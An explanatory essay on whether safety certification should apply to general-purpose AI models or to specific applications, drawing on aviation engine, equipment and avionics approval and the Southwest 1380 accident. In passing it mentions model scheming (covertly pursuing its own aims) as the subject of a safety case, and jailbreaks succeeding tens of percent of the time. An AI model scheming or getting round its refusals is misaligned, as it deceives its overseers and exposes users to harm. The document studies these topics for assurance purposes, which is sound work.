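# Certifying general-purpose AI models versus certifying specific AI applications

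## What does it mean to certify a model rather than an application?

A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product meets stated requirements. Manufacturers of medical devices and electrical goods have had their products certified for decades. For general-purpose models, it is still unsettled what the authorised body should examine. It could examine the model once, for everyone who builds on it, or it could examine each finished product, with the model as one of its parts. Aviation regulators do both, approving engines separately from the aircraft that use them.

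### One model, three products

The same large language model, which reads and writes text, could be used in a clinic's triage assistant, a coding agent and an app that writes bedtime stories for children. The triage assistant sorts patients' typed descriptions of their symptoms by urgency for a nurse. The coding agent reads a company's software, changes it and runs commands.

The model developer is the organisation that trained the model and supplies it to others. The integrators are the firms that made the three products. Each product is an application, meaning a product or system that has a stated use and includes a model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) adds the deployer, such as the hospital that uses a diagnostic tool, and the fine-tuner, who trains an existing model further for a narrower purpose. One company can hold several of these roles, and the EU's AI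 Act has its own legal definitions of them.

People rarely use a model on its own. The developer usually adds filters that block some requests, monitoring that looks for abuse, tools such as web search, and rules about who may have an account. The model and these additions together make up a deployed service. The additions can differ greatly from one use of the same model to another. The triage assistant's maker might rent access to the developer's service and get all the filters. If the developer also publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the story app's maker can run its own copy without any of those filters.

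The three products also go wrong in different ways. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) lists security vulnerabilities and poor code as concerns for coding assistance, and unsuitable material and the rights of human creators as concerns for children's stories. In triage, the obvious fear is that the product will classify a heart attack as indigestion.

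### Certification and its weaker relatives

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, provides the standard vocabulary. It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". So nobody can certify anything until someone has stated the requirements it must meet.

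In testing, the most basic activity, a laboratory determines one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure and reports the result. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, stress that testing does not include attestation, a formal statement that the thing meets its requirements. A model's score on a medical exam is a measurement of this kind. Someone still has to decide what score a triage assistant needs, and whether an exam score is relevant to triage at all.

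The formal statement is a supplier's declaration of conformity if the manufacturer makes it, and a certification if a body independent of both manufacturer and user does. Carnahan and Phelps consider declarations generally suitable where a failure would do little damage, where penalties are adequate, or where someone can pull bad products from the market. People often call a declaration "self-certification". Electropedia's *first-party attestation* entry deprecates that term because it can cause confusion with the work of certification bodies, but it still appears in the literature, including in the title of *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

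That paper also warns against confusing certification of a company's management system with certification of its AI products. An independent body can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The triage assistant's maker could hold this certificate without any outsider having checked how often the assistant misses an emergency.

Published safety frameworks are weaker still. Each sets out which model abilities would worry the developer and what it plans to do when they appear. According to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), sixteen large developers agreed to publish these frameworks after the government-led AI safety summits in the UK and Korea. A framework is a statement of intent whose content the developer chooses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them. Nine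 of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on assurance processes, meaning measures against loss of control over a model, and none gave evidence that its measures would meet its own thresholds.

Disclosure laws now require some of this. Under California's SB 53, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it, developers of the most advanced models design their own risk practices and must disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain powers to verify the companies' claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws of New York and Illinois also include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A company that complies has told the public something about its practices, but it has not shown that they are good enough. Disclosure is also a limited source of information. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) observes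 that a firm that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a firm that publishes little avoids this exposure.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose independent audits with deep access to non-public information, graded on four levels of assurance. The lowest level matches the best current practice. The top two are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Such an audit could supply the evidence for a certificate, but auditors can also report their findings without issuing one.

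Licensing differs from certification in that a licence is a permission, without which a company may not lawfully go ahead. Officials can make certification a condition of the licence, or they can decide on other grounds, such as national security. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, floated vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. The Trump administration instead set up a framework that it calls voluntary, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) regards it as licensing in practice. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in August 2026 and declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which requirements, if any, a cleared model has met, as they could if the model had a certificate.

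### Hazards, safety cases and the edge of the system

Safety engineers begin with hazards, situations that could lead to harm. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. In the triage assistant, an urgent message at the bottom of the nurse's queue is a hazard because it could cause harm if nobody reads it in time.

After identifying and controlling the hazards, engineers in many industries write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. They specify the setting as an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work and its makers have shown it to be safe. For a self-driving car, these include road layout, speed limits and weather. For the triage assistant, they might be adult patients, messages in English, and a nurse on duty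 who reads the whole queue every hour.

Work on the most advanced models starts instead from dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as giving expert help with weapons or cyberattacks. The version of Google DeepMind's safety framework that McDermid and colleagues examined sets "critical capability levels" in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and research on machine learning itself. A model above one of these levels may pose heightened risk unless the developer adds protections. McDermid and colleagues do not class dangerous capabilities as hazards, noting that a model that can acquire computers to run more copies of itself might use them to do great damage or to produce pictures of cats. They place these capabilities closer to what engineers call particular risks, where one failure can have far-reaching consequences.

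A safety case also has to define the system's boundary, which is easy to leave vague. Google DeepMind published a safety case built on an inability argument, the claim that a model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. Here the outcome was scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own aims. The outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) could not establish whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its long-term memory, tools, guardrails and scaffold (the software that lets a model act step by step). *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that every safety case record what is inside the boundary, what counts as environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change while the claim remains in force.

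The boundary can reasonably be drawn in more than one place. In *AI Safety* (2026), the system under assurance may be a bare model or an agent that already has guardrails. If an engineer then adds another protective layer around it, the whole assembly can become the system under assurance one level up. A certificate for "the AI" in the triage assistant could therefore cover the model, the deployed service or the finished application, and a clinic would need to know which.

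### Why a model has no complete list of requirements

For an application, an assessor can derive requirements from the use. The entries below are illustrations, not taken from any existing standard.

| Application | A hazard | A requirement an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Triage assistant | An urgent message lands at the bottom of the queue | The assistant flags at least a set share of past messages that nurses judged urgent |
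| Coding agent | The agent adds a security flaw to live software | The agent cannot release code until a person approves it |
| Children's story app | A child reads a violent scene | Reviewers find no such scene in a large sample of stories, including ones where the user asked for it |

Wang and colleagues explain that a defined task establishes what a right answer looks like, limits the inputs so that the assessor can cover the range of cases the system will meet, and lets a second assessor repeat the work and compare results. Assessors usually test the system on data with known outcomes that was held back from training, and count how often it gets them right.

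A general-purpose model has no specific use for an assessor to test it against. Its developer trained it on a broad objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, which nobody needs for its own sake. Evaluators therefore use benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning, but Wang and colleagues find that the connection between these benchmarks and performance on a real task is often tenuous. The same model can also behave quite differently after fine-tuning or under different instructions. The assessor cannot combine the requirements of every product into a full list, because they conflict. For example, a rule against describing wounds would suit a story app but severely limit a triage assistant. All the uses do share the model's technical properties, such as its size and the amount of computing used to train it, but Wang and colleagues consider these poor proxies for harm.

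*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through an engineering argument. Classical assurance depends on the system behaving as specified and on engineers having analysed all the hazards. Scale, further training or new scaffolding can give a model abilities that no specification mentioned, so neither condition is guaranteed.

A stated use does not solve every problem, because the triage assistant still contains a general-purpose model and patients can type anything into it. The integrator knows from the stated use which limits are needed, but still has to enforce them, for instance by passing every message that is not about symptoms straight to the nurse.

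A model can still be certified. Under ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the requirements must be stated but need not be complete. A body could certify, for example, that a model gives novices no meaningful help in making a known pathogen, provided it had a test that could establish this. The certificate would be genuine but narrow. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the danger of a narrow scope with a coffee pot standard that covers the cord but not the heating element, and so cannot give confidence that the pot is electrically safe.

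### The two positions

One school holds that safety evidence is meaningful only for a product with a stated use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its slogan in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay mainly about misuse. They point out that the malicious part of a phishing email is the linked page or the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Context matters for accidents too. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants at the US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one place and a catastrophic failure in another. If that is so, an assessor who has only the model lacks most of the facts that decide whether anyone gets hurt: who the users are, what they rely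 on the product for, and who is there to catch a mistake. Rules written for models in general would have to leave out those same facts, and Wang and colleagues expect such rules to be broad in scope and shallow in substance. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that some outputs, such as sexual abuse imagery of children, are harmful however they are used, and Wang and colleagues would permit rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort against severe risks.

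The other school starts with hazards that exist before any application does. If the model under the story app can guide a novice through a cyberattack, an assessor reading bedtime stories has no reason to look for that ability. Brundage and colleagues note that a model can also cause harm without a product launch, while its developer uses it in-house or if thieves steal it. Integrators are badly placed to find such problems, since they seldom see how the developer trained the model and cannot rebuild it. The developer can rebuild it, and fixing the model improves every application that uses it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends a modest version of the claim, that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. Brundage and colleagues also want sector-specific checks, and they want auditors to examine the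 developer's whole organisation because examining a model in isolation can mislead. But they hold that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has already examined the underlying model or system.

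## How does aviation split approval between engines, equipment and aircraft?

Aircraft makers build airliners largely from other companies' products. Boeing does not make jet engines, for example, and an engine maker can sell the same type to several aircraft makers. General Electric's CF6-80C2 has flown on the Boeing 747 and 767, the Airbus A300 and A310, and the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. Regulators therefore had to decide what they could approve once for the engine and what they had to examine again for each aircraft model that uses it.

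In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out its approval procedures in Part 21 of *Title 14* and its safety standards for large airliners in Part 25. It has separate standards for engines in Part 33 and propellers in Part 35. An engine or propeller maker that meets them receives a type certificate, the regulator's finding that a design is airworthy. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has parallel rules in its own Part 21, CS-25 for large aeroplanes, CS-E for engines and CS-P for propellers. The two sets of rules are similar, partly on purpose. When the FAA rewrote its rule on engine safety analysis in 2007, it made the requirements consistent with EASA's.

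### What the engine maker proves

The FAA's *14 CFR Part 33* (2023) covers subjects including stress, vibration, icing, lubrication and bird strikes. A turbine engine must also run for at least 150 hours in an endurance test, after which engineers take it apart and inspect the parts.

The FAA's *§ 33.94 Blade containment and rotor unbalance tests* requires a test in which engineers break off a blade while the engine is running. They release the most critical compressor or fan blade near its root at the maximum permissible speed. The engine must then contain the damage for at least 15 seconds, or until it shuts itself down, without catching fire or breaking its mounts. The most critical turbine blade must go through the same test. The FAA's advisory circular *AC 33-5* (1990), which gives guidance on how to comply, defines the critical blade as the one whose release most challenges the engine's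 containment.

Engineers also fire birds into running engines. Nobody may move the power lever for 15 seconds after a large bird goes in, and the strike must not cause any effect that the FAA classes as hazardous. The maker can use the broken-blade test in place of the large-bird test if it can show that the broken-blade test was harder on the engine.

All of this happens on a test stand, with no aircraft present, and the results hold only for the conditions that the engineers covered. So under *§ 33.7*, the FAA sets ratings and operating limitations for the engine and includes them in the certificate's data sheet. For a turbine engine, they cover thrust, rotation speed, gas temperature and time at each power setting, along with the fuel, oil and hydraulic fluid (FAA, 2013). The maker chooses which ratings to apply for, but the FAA's *AC 33.7-1* makes the take-off and maximum continuous ratings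 compulsory. These limits are roughly equivalent to a self-driving car's operational design domain. An airline that runs an engine hotter than its take-off limit, or at that limit for too long, is operating it outside the range that the certificate covers.

The maker then has to analyse how the engine could fail and how often. The aim, according to the FAA's *AC 33.75-1A*, is an acceptably low risk to the aircraft, with the permitted probability of an event falling as its severity rises. That is an odd thing to ask of a company that may not know which aircraft will carry the engine. The regulators' solution was to fix in advance a short list of events that would be dangerous on practically any aircraft. Section 33.75 names seven hazardous engine effects:

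- high-energy debris escapes from the engine
- toxic fumes enter the cabin air in amounts that could incapacitate people
- the engine produces significant thrust in the wrong direction
- a fire burns out of control
- the engine comes off its mounts
- the engine releases its propeller
- the crew cannot shut the engine down

Under the FAA's *Section 33.75*, an engine maker must predict that hazardous effects will be "extremely remote", a range of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per engine flight hour. At 10⁻⁷, a fleet that logs ten million engine hours a year would have one such event a year on average. The rates of such rare events are hard to estimate, so a maker that cannot work out the total rate precisely enough may instead show that no individual failure leads to a hazardous effect more often than 10⁻⁸ per hour.

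A failure that only stops the engine counts as a minor effect. The engine maker can leave this failure for the aircraft maker to handle, because Part 25 requires airliners to be able to continue a take-off with one engine out. The classification of an engine failure therefore depends on what the aircraft maker must do.

For some engine parts, the maker cannot calculate a reliable probability of failure. A disc, the heavy wheel that carries the blades, holds so much energy that regulators do not require the engine's casing to stop it if it breaks. EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Engines (CS-E)* (2023) requires the maker to assume that fragments of a broken disc will escape unless it has demonstrated containment. The maker can meet the probability target only by following prescribed integrity rules for designing, manufacturing and retiring the disc.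 Those rules are not enough for blades, because a bird can break a sound one, so EASA asks for a conservative estimate of the probability of blade failure, based on tests and service experience.

### The manual that goes with the engine

In its safety analysis, the engine maker also relies on things it doesn't control, such as the structure that will hold the engine and the instruments that will warn the crew. It must write these down for the aircraft maker. The FAA's *§ 33.5* covers the location of the mounts, the maximum load that the mounts and related structure may take, and the connections to pipes, wires, ducts and cowling (the removable covers around the engine). Under the FAA's *14 CFR Part 33*, the engine's manual must also state the assumptions behind the safety analysis, such as those about the reliability of safety devices and instruments. These are assumptions of use, the conditions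 an integrator must meet for a supplier's safety claim about a part to hold.

Some assumptions cover mundane details such as how much oil the engine consumes, which an aircraft maker must know to show that its oil system is adequate for a long flight. Yet for oil, EASA's list of standard assumptions included only the approved types until 2023, when EASA added the maximum consumption.

A thrust reverser redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. In the usual arrangement, described in EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2023/020/R* (2023), the reverser is not part of the engine's design. The aircraft maker has it certified with the aeroplane, and the engine maker tests the engine with a duct that imitates the reverser's mechanical and aerodynamic characteristics but generally not all its functions. EASA accepts this if the engine maker shows that a reverser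 will not harm the engine, and either names the reverser in the manual or lists the characteristics it must have, such as mass, centre of gravity and nozzle area. If the engine maker does not do this work, the engine's documents prohibit the use of any reverser, so the aircraft maker cannot assume that a use is allowed because nobody has examined it. Even when the engine maker has done the work, the aircraft maker typically has to test the actual engine and reverser together.

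### What the aircraft maker still has to prove

An engine that has a type certificate must still meet the installation requirements for the aircraft. The FAA's *Installation Requirements for Aircraft Engines* makes the FAA office in charge of the aircraft's certification responsible for approving the installation, which includes every component that is necessary for propulsion, affects control of the engines, or affects their safety between overhauls.

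The FAA's *14 CFR part 25.901* (2022) and EASA's *CS 25.901 Installation* (2022) both require the installation to comply with the engine maker's instructions, which turns the supplier's assumptions into the aircraft maker's legal duties. The newer text of the FAA's *§ 25.901* also requires compliance with the propeller's instructions. A propeller has its own certificate and safety analysis, for which the FAA limits hazardous effects to 10⁻⁷ per propeller flight hour, so the maker of a propeller-driven airliner must follow two suppliers' manuals.

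Besides following the manuals, the aircraft maker must assess the safety of the whole installation. The FAA's *AC 25.901-1* quotes the 2024 version of this duty. The installation must meet section 1309 of Part 25, the general rule for aircraft systems, under which no single failure may cause a catastrophe and any combination of failures that could cause one must be extremely improbable, about once in a billion flight hours. The FAA excepts three events from that part of the rule: rupture or burn-through of the engine case, debris from a propeller, and an uncontained rotor failure, in which pieces of a disc or other rotating part leave the engine. Each is a single failure that can bring down an aircraft, so no design could meet the rule without these exceptions.

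Section 25.903 sets a different test for a rotor burst, requiring the aircraft maker to take design precautions to minimise the hazard. The FAA has explained that this does not specifically require features to contain the fragments. Aircraft makers reduce the hazard mainly through layout. They assume that a third of a disc flies out, trace the paths it could take through the wing and fuselage, and route duplicate hydraulic lines and control cables far enough apart that one fragment will not cut them all. Under FAA guidance AC 20-128A, the chance of catastrophe from such a fragment may be at most one in twenty.

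Multiplying the two companies' figures then gives the rate of catastrophes. If discs threw a large fragment once in a hundred million engine hours, and each fragment had a one-in-twenty chance of being fatal to the aircraft, a catastrophe would occur once in two billion engine hours. Neither the engine maker, by improving discs, nor the aircraft maker, by moving cables, could reach that figure alone.

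### Equipment: approved to make, not to install

Smaller items have a simpler approval process. The FAA publishes Technical Standard Orders (TSOs), each of which sets a minimum performance standard for one kind of article, such as seat belts, altimeters or satellite navigation receivers. A manufacturer that meets the standard receives an authorisation under Part 21, which approves the design and allows the manufacturer to produce it. EASA's equivalent is the ETSO. Neither agency's authorisation includes permission to install the article in an aircraft.

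The maker of a navigation receiver tests it on a bench against standard levels of heat, vibration and electrical interference, and measures how accurately it fixes a position. These tests do not show that the power supply in a particular aircraft stays within those levels, that the antenna will have a clear view of the sky, or that the receiver will not interfere with the radio next to it.

The maker also does not know what a wrong position would lead to. An error of a few hundred metres is a nuisance if the pilots only glance at a map for general orientation, but it could kill everyone on board if the autopilot is following the same receiver towards a runway in cloud. So the installer must show that the equipment suits its intended function on this aircraft, that the installation stays within the equipment's limitations, and that the aircraft can tolerate the equipment's failures. The benefit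 of the authorisation is that the installer does not have to repeat the bench tests.

### Shared computers and partitioning

In older jets, each electronic function usually had its own box, and one supplier delivered the hardware and software together. Integrated modular avionics replaces many of these boxes with a shared platform of processors, memory and data networks that runs programs from different suppliers. The Airbus A380 and Boeing 787 use it. The platform is the closest thing aviation has to a general-purpose component, because its supplier does not need to know every program that will run on it and the aircraft maker can add more later.

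The guidance for approving such systems is DO-297, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2005 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-124. It divides the work into six tasks. The platform's supplier gains acceptance for its modules, and each program's supplier gains acceptance for the program. An integrator then shows that the modules and programs work together as a system, and the aircraft maker shows that the system works on the aircraft. The other two tasks cover changes and the reuse of modules or programs in other projects. The regulator approves a module for flight only as part of an aircraft, but it can accept the module before then, acknowledging that it meets its stated requirements. Later projects can count that acceptance toward their own approval.

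Separate acceptance works only if a fault in one program cannot upset another. If a cabin lighting program shared memory with the pilots' airspeed display, a bug in the lighting software could overwrite the airspeed. Every program on the computer would then have to be developed as rigorously as the most critical one. A change to any program would also mean reassessing the others, and twenty programs form 190 pairs that might interfere.

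Partitioning removes most of this burden. Hardware blocks any program that tries to write outside its assigned memory. The platform also runs programs on a fixed schedule. The airspeed display might get 20 milliseconds in every 100, and when the lighting program's turn ends, the platform takes the processor back even if the program has hung. The network limits messages in a similar way. The platform's supplier demonstrates this isolation once, and each program's supplier can then make the case for its own program alone, provided that the program stays within its allotment.

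The isolation has limits. A platform failure can stop many functions at once, so the aircraft maker has to place critical functions on more than one computer and analyse what happens when a whole computer fails. The integrator writes the tables that allot memory and processor time, and a mistake in them undermines the platform's guarantees. In processors with several cores, programs on different cores also compete for the same memory and can slow each other down. EASA and the FAA issued separate guidance on multicore processors, AMC 20-193 in 2022 and AC 20-193 in 2024.

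The general-purpose platform could be assessed because its own function is narrow. It supplies processor time, memory and message delivery to the programs people run on it, and engineers can state each of these as a number and test it. A program's supplier is still responsible for whether the program calculates the right airspeed.

### Southwest flight 1380

On 17 April 2018, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737-700, half an hour after take-off from New York. A fatigue crack had grown in the blade's root until the blade came off and struck the fan case, the strong ring around the fan, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation summary, *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization, Southwest Airlines Flight 1380*.

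The damage then spread to the nacelle, the housing around the engine, which regulators certify as part of the aircraft. Fragments of the blade flew forwards into the inlet. The impact also bent the fan case, and the bending spread to the ring that holds the inlet. Parts of the inlet broke away. The impact also loaded a fitting at the bottom of the fan cowl, the pair of large covers over the fan case. The cowl cracked, its three latches gave way, and large pieces tore off. One piece struck the fuselage beside a window. The window came out, the cabin lost pressure, and one passenger died.

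Both makers had examined blade failure before the engine was certified in 1996 and the aircraft in 1997. But the certification test covered an impact at the top of the engine, according to the industry news service ch-aviation. On flight 1380 the blade struck near the bottom, close to the fitting, where Boeing's later analyses found the cowl more likely to fail. The fragments also flew forwards at a steeper angle than in the tests and did more damage to the inlet than in the tests or Boeing's analyses. The cowl's designers had not accounted for any load through the fitting, and the stresses were higher than calculated.

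The FAA's definition of the critical blade helps to explain the gap. The engine maker looks for the blade release that most challenges containment, and where around the ring the blade strikes may matter little for that purpose. But the location mattered enormously for the cowl. The worst case for the component was therefore different from the worst case for the aircraft, which neither maker could have found without the other's data.

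The boundary was not the only problem. Inspectors missed the crack at an overhaul in 2012, and a similar failure on another Southwest 737 in 2016 had given warning. Better inspections had found 15 more cracked blades by August 2019. Nobody seems to have cut corners, either. Aviation Week's *NTSB Questions FAA’s Nacelle Certification Review Conclusions* reports that reviews of both certification programmes found that Boeing and the engine's maker, CFM International, could not have foreseen the chain of events with the methods of the time.

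The NTSB (2019) asked the FAA to have Boeing redesign the cowl and to have airlines retrofit it. It also asked the FAA and EASA to change their engine and aircraft rules to require engine and aircraft makers to work together. The makers would analyse every critical place where a blade could strike, under all operating conditions, along with how the blade breaks up and the loads it puts on the nacelle. They would then develop a method to ensure that the nacelle's design fully accounts for the findings.

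The regulators disagreed about how much needed to change. The FAA concluded that Part 25 was adequate but that aircraft makers needed better guidance on complying with it. The NTSB asked why the FAA considered the rules adequate when Europe was amending its own. EASA had found that some certification projects had not sufficiently addressed the loads and movements that an engine passes to the nacelle. Under its 2023 amendment, engine makers should consider blades released at other angles, supply data on how the points of contact between engine and aircraft move, and allow for differences between the test inlet and the real one. They should also assess the threat from debris with the aircraft maker "where possible", which is weaker than the mandate the NTSB wanted. In its guidance, EASA had already asked the two makers to agree on the computer model of the engine. Airbus wanted one rule to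 keep its older, broader wording so that engine makers would continue to consider later effects as well as containment. EASA replied that other provisions covered this.

Repairs to the existing fleet are still under way. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) requires stronger fan cowls on this generation of 737s, and a related exemption sets a deadline of 31 July 2028, more than ten years after the accident, for changes to the inlet, cowl and exhaust nozzle. *The FAA Wants to Look Deeper Into the 737NG’s Fan Blades* (de Vries, 2026) reports that the FAA has also proposed tougher blade inspections for 4,553 engines on US-registered aircraft.

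### What makes a component certificate usable

A component certificate is usable if an integrator can rely on it without repeating the supplier's work. The aviation cases suggest seven conditions for this, which an AI model's certificate would also have to meet to serve the same purpose.

1. The claim makes sense without knowledge of the final product. An assessor can check that an engine contains a broken blade, or that a computer keeps two programs apart, before any aircraft exists. "Safe to fly" is not a claim of this kind.

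2. The certificate has limits, and they match the evidence. Integrators can read the permitted temperatures, speeds and fluids in a public data sheet, and they know that a use nobody examined, such as an untested thrust reverser, lies outside them.

3. The supplier hands over its assumptions of use in writing. They have to be specific enough for the integrator to check, as a maximum load or a rate of oil consumption is.

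4. The integrator has a legal duty to meet those assumptions and to show a regulator that it has done so. Without section 25.901, the engine manual would be advice.

5. Failures cross the boundary only in ways that both sides understand. Partitioning achieves this by blocking most of the routes. Where engineers cannot block them, as between an engine and its cowl, the supplier and the integrator have to analyse the worst cases together, using the real parts or a model that both accept.

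6. Someone remains answerable for the whole. The aircraft maker assesses the complete installation, including failures that the supplier rated as minor, and no stack of component certificates replaces that assessment.

7. The certified component stays the same, and news about it travels. A type certificate covers a defined design, with separate rules for modified aircraft. When a blade cracks on one airline's engine, the maker and the regulator must be able to find every other engine of that type and tell its operator what to inspect.

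## Why might safety evidence hold only for a stated use?

Without knowing which aircraft will carry a jet engine, an engineer can test whether its casing would stop a broken blade from escaping. People who want regulators to assess AI applications doubt that many useful claims about a general-purpose model can be checked without knowing its use. They accept that a model has measurable properties, but the same measured flaw can cause deaths in one product and waste a little time in another.

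### One error rate, two products

Suppose a model answers 1% of questions wrongly. A triage service that runs on it receives 10,000 questions a day, 500 of which describe emergencies. If the model errs as often on emergencies as on everything else, the service mishandles 5 emergencies a day. If a clinician reviews the answers and catches 90% of the mistakes, about one mishandled emergency gets through every two days.

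A tool that drafts office emails with the same model and traffic produces 100 faulty drafts a day. If each takes three minutes to fix, a hundred people together spend five hours a day fixing them.

Only the 1% comes from testing the model. The traffic, the share of emergencies and the clinician's catch rate all belong to the application, and they can change the result just as much. A clinician who catches half of the mistakes lets 2.5 mishandled emergencies through each day. This is a realistic worry because people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Some services have no clinician. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that recommends how urgently to seek care, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage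 recommendations* points out that the feature's errors may reach patients directly.

Even the 1% error rate may not apply to the service, because an average over all questions can hide a higher rate on the ones that matter. If 20 of the 100 daily errors fall among the 500 emergencies, the error rate for emergencies is 4%, although the error rate in a test on the full mix would still be 1%. The kind of error is also important, because sending a healthy person to hospital mostly wastes resources, while telling someone with a heart attack to wait can kill them.

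### Harmful requests that look harmless

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to deliberate misuse in their essay for AI Snake Oil. In their phishing example, the model handles only an ordinary-looking email because the attacker keeps the malicious web page away from it.

Attackers can do this with many kinds of request because they choose how much context to supply. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. They also argue that a model that never wrote a false sentence could still be used for disinformation, because a propagandist could have it summarise real news stories accurately and then add the misleading framing. They cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much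 as false content did.

They therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses already stop much phishing, whoever wrote it. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's past activity. An analyst who can see hundreds of requests from one customer, and perhaps the finished attack, has far more evidence than a model that must judge one request at a time.

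Narayanan and Kapoor grant a few exceptions, including child sexual abuse imagery and copyrighted text that a model has memorised and can reproduce. They also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the subject consented. They still think a blanket refusal to generate nudes is worthwhile, because the world can do without AI nudes much more easily than without AI emails.

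Their argument is weaker where one AI agent does the whole job. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has the incriminating context, and its developer could reasonably train it to stop. With some extra effort, an attacker could bring back the original problem by splitting the work between several accounts or models. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the argument applies less strongly to accidents. They leave aside people who rely too much on flawed medical or legal advice, and say that studying models makes sense for understanding those harms. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, is therefore less opposed to their essay than the two titles suggest.

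### The safety engineers' version

Engineers reached a similar position through accidents, long before language models. McDermid and colleagues give the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its makers must limit the force it can apply and put great effort into the control software. In a factory the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, so the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before anyone approaches and switch it back on from a safe distance. An assessor who examined the robot without knowing where it would be used could not tell which protections to look for.

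The car industry has a procedure for assessing a part before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. The standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues have found the procedure difficult in practice, and describe an electric motor on which one of them advised. A car might have one motor on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. The supplier had to consider every layout, which was more complex than analysing one actual car. Nobody could list every plausible use of a language model the way a supplier can list the plausible layouts for a motor.

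Whether a test result is good or bad also depends on context. In traditional safety engineering, the target for unsafe failures might be one per million hours of operation or lower. In tests of AI models, jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, have succeeded tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues remark that this seems very far from acceptable, but they question whether it is, because the answer depends on the use. Patients who want help with chest pain have little reason to jailbreak a triage assistant, while a public chatbot will attract people who do have a reason.

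Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes to supply the missing context by writing an operational design domain for each use of an AI system, as makers of self-driving cars already do for their vehicles. For AI in general, the description would cover five things:

- the field of use, such as law or health
- the people involved, including users, supervisors and those whose data the system processes
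- the points where data enters the system and results leave it
- the characteristics, such as age, disability or language, that might expose some people to more harm
- the assets at stake, such as data, money and equipment

The assessor then checks these categories for hazards and rates each hazard by its probability and severity. In the language category, for example, the triage assistant's assessor would have to consider patients who describe their pain in a second language. A company that wants to use one model in several fields would need a separate assessment for each intended use, because even a risk that appears in all of them can have different sources and consequences in each.

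Khlaaf also objects to treating safety as a matter of alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Engineers call what people want from a system a requirement, and a system can meet its requirements and still hurt someone. A triage assistant might rank every message correctly from what the patient typed, as its designers intended, and still fail a patient who left out the most important symptom.

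To support the proposal, Khlaaf points to aviation, where regulators certify particular aircraft designs and have no standard assessment for "generic" vehicles. This is true of whole aircraft, but regulators also certify engines that many aircraft use. The comparison therefore does not rule out certifying a model, though it suggests that the certificate could not cover everything people might do with the model.

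Bloomfield and Rushby look at the protections an engineer could add. Their preferred approach is to put little trust in the AI and surround it with guards, simpler components that check or limit what it does. A stated use makes guards much easier to design. If a car's vision system reports a bicycle on a motorway, for instance, a second component can override the report because bicycles are not allowed there. (Its designers would have to be careful, since cyclists do occasionally end up on motorways.)

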